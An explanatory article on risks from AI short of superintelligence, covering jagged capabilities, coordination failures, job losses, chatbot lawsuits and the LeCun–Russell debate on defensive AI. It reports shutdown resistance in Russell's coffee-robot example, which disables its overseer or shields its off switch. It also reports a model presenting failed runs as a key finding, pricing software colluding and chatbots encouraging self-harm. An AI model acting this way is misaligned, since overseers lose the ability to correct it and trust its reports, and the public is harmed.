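# Reducing risk with specialised and coordinating AI, and the dangers of AI short of superintelligence

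## What is being compared

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's writing is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built such a system, but far less capable AI can already break into computer networks, displace workers and keep prices high. Some researchers argue that this less capable AI can also reduce risk, either by guarding against a particular danger or by helping people, firms and states reach agreements that they now fail to reach.

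"Competent AI" is a useful name for AI that does valuable or dangerous tasks at least as well as skilled people but doesn't surpass humans at nearly everything. The best-known examples are general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, each of which people can use for many different tasks. A model is working as an AI agent when it takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

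An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The term refers to the size of the harm, whatever kind of machine, if any, causes it. A superintelligence might pose no such risk if its makers got its goals right, while competent AI short of superintelligence might contribute to one, for example by helping a terrorist group make a pandemic virus. "AI short of superintelligence" therefore doesn't mean "harm short of extinction", though the two are easily confused.

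### An uneven line

Current AI systems have uneven abilities, so they don't fit on a single scale that runs from competent AI up to superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, calls current ability "jagged" because leading systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones.

AI's greatest strengths are in mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI had not released it by mid-November. By then, physicists appointed by the company had affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

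In software, the usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate drops to one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers, at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, timed experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

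The figure of 27 hours is less certain than it looks, and a model at its horizon still fails half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human timings hardly changes the speed of growth. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be as little as about 12 or as much as 62.

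There is also a gap between test tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates that convert models' benchmark scores into METR's units with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam objects more to extrapolating from METR's chart than to METR's own measurements, but a gap that wide is a reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of work in any job.

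Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something closer to a job. It gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

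In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six tested met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. But by the October round, Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models' failure on all the remaining tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can do none of Epoch's work.

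The models seem to lack judgement about their own output. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had Fable 5.2 rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in work that might have taken a person months, but the first version was dull and the next was childish. The model fixed each problem in minutes but identified none of them itself.

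This unevenness makes it harder to reduce risk. Success at breaking into a network is easy to check, so a model can become dangerous at it long before anyone would trust the same model to plan a research project. Some kinds of protection should also arrive early, because success at finding holes in one's own software can be checked too. Help with judging whether a settlement is fair to both sides will probably come later, because that question has no checkable answer.

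### Specialised systems, coordination tools and agents that deal with each other

Proposals to reduce risk with competent AI often run together ideas that can succeed or fail independently.

A specialised system is an AI system built for, or confined to, one bounded task, whatever model it runs on. One example is a program that checks each order for synthetic DNA and flags sequences from dangerous pathogens. The program does not need broad judgement, and it can work even if rivals do not trust each other. Its value depends on whether it prevents more harm than attackers can add by using AI themselves.

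That last question concerns the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, given the resources each needs. The balance can shift even when both sides get the same tool. Suppose that an attacker spends eight days finding a flaw in some software and two days exploiting it, while the defender spends eight days finding the flaw and eight more repairing it and getting the repair onto every machine. AI then cuts the search to one day for both. The attacker's total falls from ten days to three and the defender's from sixteen to nine. Both save seven days, but the defender now needs three times as long as the attacker, up from 1.6 times. Other factors favour the defender, who can search the code before anyone else sees it and can protect every user with a single repair. Which effect is larger depends on the danger as well as on the model's ability.

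A coordination tool is an AI system that helps parties find, make or keep agreements. The parties are still people, or the firms and states that people run, and they can reject its suggestions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions using such tools to search a wider range of possible settlements than negotiators could, to mediate, and to monitor agreements. Monitoring is a form of verification, which means checking that a party keeps to what it agreed. Even a technically excellent tool can achieve nothing if one side suspects that the other side's engineers built it.

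AI agents that coordinate with one another differ from coordination tools because people no longer take part in the conversation. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. For example, two assistants might haggle over a used car while the buyer and the seller are asleep. Such an agent can also be a coordination tool for its owner, so the categories partly overlap. But an agreement among agents doesn't necessarily serve their principals, let alone anyone else. Hammond and colleagues add that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also motivate each side to adopt AI to get ahead of the other. Handing a conflict to capable agents may just speed it up.

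### Why rivals race

In a coordination problem, each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than an available agreement would. For example, two AI companies, A and B, might each choose between being cautious, which means testing a new model thoroughly before releasing it, and racing to release it first. The numbers below are invented and rank how good each outcome is for each company, with higher numbers being better.

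| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by racing. A gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

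This can happen even if neither company is reckless or badly informed. Talking to each other doesn't help much. If they promise each other to be cautious and A fully believes B, A still does better by breaking its promise, unless something else changes the payoffs, such as an inspection that would probably expose a company racing alone.

The result depends on the order of the numbers. If both companies fear an accident with an untested model enough to rate racing alone at 2 instead of 4, each does best to be cautious when the other is cautious, and to race only when the other races. The only obstacle to the good outcome is then doubt about what the other company will do, which a coordination tool could remove by giving each side solid evidence about its rival. Which version fits a real race is a factual question, and the companies themselves may not know the answer.

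### How groups of AI agents fail

The same logic applies to AI agents, though it covers only part of what can go wrong among them. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and, where it is, whether the agents share a goal.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Cars can safely drive on the left or the right, as long as they all use the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to prevent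 much of this miscoordination, except when there is no time to communicate.

A conflict here is a situation in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. This is broader than the usual meaning, since nobody has to fight. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for one owner, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table. The race between the two companies is also a conflict in this sense. Making the agents more capable would not solve the problem, because a better assistant would have the same incentive to book every table and would do it faster.

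Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, and profit margins rose where the stations had competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. The programs may not have been designed to do this, since software that learns from profits can learn to avoid price wars.

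The race table describes two petrol stations just as well as two AI companies. For the stations, caution means keeping the price high and racing means undercutting the other station. Both owners would like to get 3, but drivers, whose interests the table leaves out, are better off when both stations race. An AI system that is good at bringing the parties to 3 and 3 would make the public safer if the parties were AI companies, but would make drivers pay more for petrol if they were petrol stations.

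## Harms from present AI and the dispute over attention

AI tools that help people coordinate would do little about some of the harm AI does today, because that harm has little to do with failed agreements. If a firm replaces its illustrators with an image generator, the firm gains and the illustrators lose, and there may be no deal that both would prefer. A coordination tool also wouldn't help much when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. Critics often point to harms like these when they complain that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from the damage AI already does.

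That complaint combines three claims: that present harms matter, that they matter more than the risk of extinction, and that work on extinction takes attention or money from work on present harms. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The second depends on probabilities and values. The third is a factual question, which researchers have begun to test.

### Jobs

Goldman Sachs keeps a running count of layoffs that companies blame on AI. The total from May 2023 to October 2026 was 208,000, or about 5,000 a month, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The bank's economists include a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, so the count excludes jobs lost when companies don't replace people who leave.

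The count could also be too high, since a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar tally, which recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all the cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements, or a change in how firms explain their layoffs, could move the total that much without any change in AI's ability to do office work.

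Even a company that honestly blames AI for job cuts may not have replaced the workers with software. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, argued in April that companies are spending the money for these jobs on AI, whether or not AI is doing the work. A company might, for example, sack support staff to pay for data centres. Jobs cut for that reason might come back when the spending slows, but jobs that software now does probably won't.

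Goldman has also modelled the effect instead of relying on company announcements. As of June, it estimated that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs wouldn't show that AI has created work overall, because one figure counts announcements and the other measures distance from a trend. The construction jobs also end when the building is finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

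A study of hiring gives a much larger number, 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs in the US. Irwin and Brown (2026) describe it in *1m+ missing jobs*. The study is by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. Most of the gap comes from employers not hiring people, rather than laying them off.

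The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, puts it at roughly 3 million jobs. He based his trend line on 2015–2019, when employment in these industries grew by a steady 1.9% a year, whereas the longer period includes the slump after the 2008 financial crisis. He may also be counting a somewhat different set of industries. Neither trend line shows what would have happened without AI, because other things changed too. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree.

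The timing also suggests that AI didn't cause the whole gap. The Burning Glass Institute, in *Axios Macro* (2026), put the start of the white-collar decline at late 2022. ChatGPT came out only that November, and it could do far less than today's models. AI can't have caused the early losses, though it may well be prolonging them.

Comparing industries gives better evidence. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the wider economy it hardly changed. A cause that affected all employers equally would not produce that difference, but higher interest rates could, because they affect some employers more than others. The same caution applies to Goldman's finding that, across industries, heavier use of AI goes with weaker job growth and higher unemployment.

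Younger and older workers both seem to suffer, in different ways. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data suggesting that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession. Among people who have lost a job, those 35 or older are the worst affected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that their search for work takes about five weeks longer.

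The shortage of junior posts may be partly a coordination problem. Every firm eventually needs experienced staff, but each can save money by letting AI do the routine work and hiring people other firms have trained. If every firm does this, no new staff are trained. An agreement to share the cost of training might leave every firm better off, though workers AI has already displaced would gain little.

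Together, the figures suggest that AI is probably reducing hiring in some white-collar occupations. They don't show how much of the 1.5 million shortfall AI caused, and they are weak evidence of a general collapse in work. In August, Goldman still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, the bank described them in a memo as spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

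### Chatbots in court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product. OpenAI replies that it already has parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users.

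Florida had sued first, in June, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Florida's lawyers rely partly on chat logs connected to a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI. The count is unofficial, and one state complaint on the blog's list, from Pennsylvania, appears to concern a different chatbot company, Character.AI.

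Eighty lawsuits don't establish a rate of harm, because the number of people who sue depends on publicity and lawyers as well as injuries. Any product with very many users will also have some who become deluded or suicidal for unrelated reasons. To estimate how many users' delusions or suicidal thoughts ChatGPT made worse, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, and legal complaints don't include that comparison.

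The states could also win without the court deciding how many people were harmed. They rely on consumer-protection law, so much of the argument will be over whether OpenAI misled the public about risks it knew of.

The chat logs are stronger evidence than the job statistics in one respect, because a jury can read exactly what the chatbot wrote to someone in the days before a death, while nobody can inspect a job that an employer never advertised. The logs may be enough to show that the product behaved badly in a particular case, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the person would have acted anyway.

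### The complaint about attention

Mollick, the professor whose experiment with Auden's course illustrated AI's uneven abilities, thinks the extinction debate leaves too little room for problems like these. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He worries that once panic about AI becomes panic about everyone dying, nobody can discuss anything else, though he doesn't say that jobs matter more than survival. He would like governments to encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and people to think more about benefits such as tutoring.

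Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a harsher charge in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that a decade of extinction warnings has mainly enriched the companies that build AI, because investors conclude that the technology is immensely powerful and put in billions more. He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. If Marcus is right about how investors react, even someone who cared only about extinction would have reason to keep quiet.

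AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated systems, objects to the reasoning behind the warnings as well as to their effects. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are real but criticise the practice of multiplying a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. Under that method, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, however severe, including violations of their rights.

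They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because a future superintelligence would either stay under control, so profits would continue, or kill everyone, so profits would no longer matter. Worrying about it therefore costs a company nothing today, while a rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots might drive away customers. This argument works only if the worry leads to no restrictions. Some demands in the October lawsuits would stop OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless the company could demonstrate that such models share human values, which would be inconvenient for a company that wants to automate its own research.

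### The case for putting extinction first

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match what people intend) and is not clearly on track to have one. The post had drawn 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it.

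If the estimate is anywhere near right, the case for priority doesn't depend on counting future generations, which Müller and Spielkamp object to. A 10% chance of killing about 8 billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, all of them among people alive today. A research programme that reduced the danger by a thousandth, from 10% to 9.99%, would save 800,000 lives on average. A second reason for priority is that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out. A government that handles layoffs badly, by contrast, can change the law and compensate people later.

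That calculation depends on the 10% figure. If the true figure is 0.1%, the same programme saves 8,000 lives on average, and a good suicide-prevention scheme might compete with it. Nobody can check the figure against past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. Müller and Spielkamp call such numbers false precision, since they are personal judgements about something that has never happened. Some people also dispute that AI researchers are the right people to ask. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator on its future. Marcus adds that those who give these warnings have never explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing them all.

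These objections are good reasons to distrust the 10% figure, but much weaker reasons to think the risk is tiny. If 0.1% and 10% seem about equally likely to be the true risk, the average is still about 5%. To justify giving extinction a lower priority, a critic needs a positive argument that it is very improbable, or that the available work wouldn't reduce the risk.

Marcus makes the second kind of argument when he says that none of the safety research sponsored by people worried about extinction has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. A programme that doesn't reduce the risk has no value, whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. Work on present harms has an advantage because its results are easier to see. Nobody can observe the probability of extinction falling from 10% to 9.99%, but a regulator can measure whether a new safeguard makes a chatbot less likely to encourage self-harm.

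The dispute also involves a moral disagreement that better estimates wouldn't settle. Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On that view, a government owes protection to a teenager using a chatbot today even if spending the same money in a laboratory would prevent more expected deaths. This supports a minimum level of protection for people whom AI is harming now, but it doesn't rule out spending all the remaining money on preventing extinction.

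### Testing for crowding out

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a hypothesis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

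Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. If Mollick's fear were correct as a description of individual minds, reading about catastrophe should have reduced their worry about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about these harms than about extinction to begin with.

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against a psychological version of the distraction claim, but they did not study legislatures or budgets, where crowding out would cause most of its harm. Money and time are scarce in a way that worry isn't. A person filling in a survey can be very concerned about ten things, but a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill before the summer has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The study's participants also read only a few headlines, which is a much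 weaker experience than months of coverage in which one story pushes others off the front page.

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, critics say that talk of extinction has four effects that distract from present harms. For each alleged effect, the researchers ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it and, if so, whether it would be a distraction.

| Alleged effect | Is it happening? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
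|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence: ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the money and the fear | Not necessarily: money can support work on both kinds of harm |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics, politicians and civil society | Probably not: they already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries lobby this way |
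| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence: they also respond publicly to present failures | Doubtful: OpenAI allegedly restricted staff from reporting safety risks at all | It could, if companies played down present harms |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | Mostly not: California passed laws on deepfakes | The governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks | It could in principle |

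The first row is the main answer to Marcus. Investment did grow alongside talk of extinction, but a successful product would have both attracted investors and frightened people. To show that the warnings themselves brought in money, Marcus would need evidence such as investors putting in more after prominent warnings than after new products, and he reports none. But Swoboda and colleagues haven't shown that the warnings had no effect, and it isn't absurd to think that "this could end the world" works as advertising.

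They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they don't say it is false. They note that even if all four effects were real, distraction wouldn't automatically follow, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about a biased hiring system might spend money on cleaning up its training data, while someone worried about a superintelligence might think that this achieves nothing.

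The evidence has some weaknesses. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, when extinction was a smaller part of public debate. One example of a government dealing with present harms is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One of the researchers, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the researchers are not entirely disinterested. But their reasoning is public, and a critic can answer it row by row.

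The lawsuits are more recent evidence on whether talk of extinction drives out concern about present harms. Warnings from inside the AI companies were all over the news in September 2026, and eight states still sued OpenAI over present harms five weeks after Hubinger's post. *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the suits also cover the company's recent trouble with "rogue agents". The attorneys general evidently saw no need to choose between protecting children and restricting self-improving AI. However, a lawsuit takes months to prepare, so the September warnings may have come too late to influence it much. The effort was also smaller than the one against Meta in 2023, which 42 attorneys general joined (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

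Müller and Spielkamp's best evidence concerns money and access. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, and that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

These facts show that people worried about extinction have money and influence. Whether they crowd out work on present harms depends on what would have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy grew out of a project at GiveWell, which recommends charities, so without its interest in alignment it might have given the $336 million to global health and nothing to groups like AlgorithmWatch. The case for crowding out is stronger in the Senate, because senators and their staff have limited time. But an hour that an adviser spends on catastrophic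 risk might otherwise have gone to present harms, competition with China, or something unrelated to AI.

There is little evidence yet that talk of extinction has seriously weakened work on present harms. Such an effect is most plausible on a small scale, for example in a single committee's schedule or a single institute's research agenda, and an average across the whole public debate could miss it.

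### When present harms add up

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025) argues in *Two types of AI existential risk* that the two camps draw the line between present harms and existential risk in the wrong place. Existential risk is usually pictured as what she calls decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe, typically one in which a superintelligence escapes control and wipes out or permanently subdues humanity. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms from AI interact and gradually weaken a society until an event it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

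AI systems could contribute to a crisis without being superintelligent or aiming to harm anyone. Suppose forged videos become so common that people stop believing official announcements, unemployment among young graduates makes politics more hostile, and criminals with AI tools break into power companies more often. A country might cope with any one of these problems. Then a long blackout hits, the government tells people where to find water, and half of them assume the message is fake.

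If Kasirzadeh is right, present harms can be the early stages of an existential risk, so the choice between addressing one or the other is sometimes a false one. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until society can no longer act together against a great danger. They suspect that researchers neglect such paths because long, complex causal chains are hard to model, but acknowledge that showing this would take further research.

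The distinction doesn't remove the need to choose, however. Societies have lived through mass unemployment, propaganda and long blackouts without collapsing for good. An accumulative catastrophe requires harms to reinforce each other faster than people can repair the damage, and then to cross a point of no return. Nobody knows where that point lies for AI. Without evidence about it, almost any harm could qualify as a step towards the end of civilisation, and the label would no longer help anyone set priorities.

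Where the idea gives guidance, it gives priority to preventing present harms that weaken a society's ability to respond, such as attacks on infrastructure or the loss of trusted information. If one person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, that is terrible, but it probably doesn't move civilisation any closer to collapse. That harm deserves attention for the victim's sake, without any argument about existential risk.

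Decisive risk would also remain, since measures such as retraining laid-off illustrators would not help anyone control a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument that AI endangers humanity only through ordinary human failings such as carelessness and greed, so correcting those failings would make special work on superintelligence unnecessary. They reply that some dangers may need measures that nobody would think of without studying superintelligence directly. If "human failing" covers every possible mistake in building such a machine, the argument is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

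The two agendas overlap most where competent AI could contribute to a disaster, as with network intrusions and engineered pathogens. Someone worried about this year's ransomware and someone worried about human extinction can both want hospitals to patch their software and DNA suppliers to screen their orders, even if they disagree about how likely either disaster is.

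## The proposal to defend with specialised AI

A hospital can use AI to defend its network against criminals who use AI to break in. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, went further in 2019, arguing that a machine built only to stop dangerous AI could protect people even from a superintelligence. He made the argument in a public Facebook thread with several other prominent researchers. The forum LessWrong has a full transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

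The thread began with an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

### The coffee robot

The robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose delivery is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot scores 0.99 on average if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is the best plan whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero, even if nobody programmed the robot to have fear or ambition. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because many different goals make the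 same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on.

LeCun replied that designers would obviously add safeguards to the objective, just as carmakers include brakes. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for disabling a person is enough to make the robot leave the button alone. But a penalty only covers what the designers thought of. Zador pointed out that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. This would earn the robot its full point again without triggering the penalty. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

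LeCun agreed that designers can't foresee everything and must be able to correct objectives later. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved the opposite, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. The correction worked because Facebook still controlled its own software, and the force field would prevent such control.

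LeCun proposed building a second machine as a last resort, "designed solely to neutralize" the dangerous one. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador similarly imagined "protector robots" whose only goal is to stop other robots from killing people. Russell called this terrifying and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, took Russell to mean that the defending robots would carry weapons and might have faulty goals. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems but not people.

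### What the defending machine would need

LeCun's claim depends on specialists beating generalists, which they often do when the rules are fixed. A chess program on a laptop beats a chatbot that has to work out the moves itself, although the chatbot could run the chess program too. But a dangerous AI system can attack in ways the defender wasn't trained to handle. If the defender is excellent at spotting malicious code, the attacker can bribe a technician instead. To anticipate that, the defender needs to know about as much about the world as the attacker does, and then it is no longer specialised. The premise is therefore strongest for well-defined tasks, such as recognising a known type of malicious program.

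The defender also needs to know which agents to neutralise. Suppose 10 million AI agents are running and 100 of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 99 threats and raise about 100,000 false alarms. An AI police force that shut down every flagged agent would do enormous damage, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

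LeCun's condition about similar computing resources could be wrong in either direction. An attacker needs only one hole while the defender must close them all, so the attacker may win with far fewer resources. But the defender need not settle for equal resources. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes this point in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019) proposes that society prepare before any hostile superintelligent agent exists, by running simulated contests between AI attackers and AI defenders and then deploying defences with a wide margin. These defences would limit what any untrusted party could physically do, so nobody would have to identify the hostile machine first, but they would require a great deal of surveillance. Drexler also acknowledges that nominally defensive weapons can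 be used to attack, which can start arms races.

Finally, the defender has to be trustworthy. LeCun suggested that if AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program, the generator, produces fake images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator keeps producing the same thing. For a defender, this means that an opponent with enough attempts will find any fixed blind spot, so the defender has to keep learning and somebody has to check what it learns.

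Bengio wondered whether part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can solve the problem of faulty goals, and Russell was not.

Bengio also warned that even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted, nobody could rule out someone using AI stupidly or out of greed for power. He noted that this is worrying even without superintelligence. Nielsen (2025) similarly argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible.

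LeCun's police would not help much if a terrorist used an obedient model to design a virus, because there would be no rogue machine to neutralise. Defenders would have to guard what the terrorist needs, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, or protect the intended targets.

### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

Drexler's report also questions why anyone would need to build the dangerous machine in the first place. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services.

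Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as translate a book for a publisher or read a hospital's scans. He calls a system that does such a task for a client a service. The task is bounded. A translation program, for example, takes in one text, produces another with a limited amount of computing, and is then finished. It might translate better if it knew more history or chemistry, but that knowledge wouldn't give it any use for extra computers or a longer life.

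This resembles LeCun's remark that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But Russell's robot disables a person on the way, even though fetching coffee is also a bounded task. The translation program is safer because it can only produce text. Designers need to limit a system's abilities as well as its purpose.

Larger jobs combine several services, including some that coordinate the others. Drexler applies the same idea to AI research, which consists of tasks such as designing training methods and testing the results. AI can take over these tasks one by one. Progress could become very fast without any program rewriting itself, because one set of tools would build the next while people decided what to release. Eventually, one service would develop new services on request. Together, the services could then do anything a general agent could do, which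 is why Drexler calls them comprehensive.

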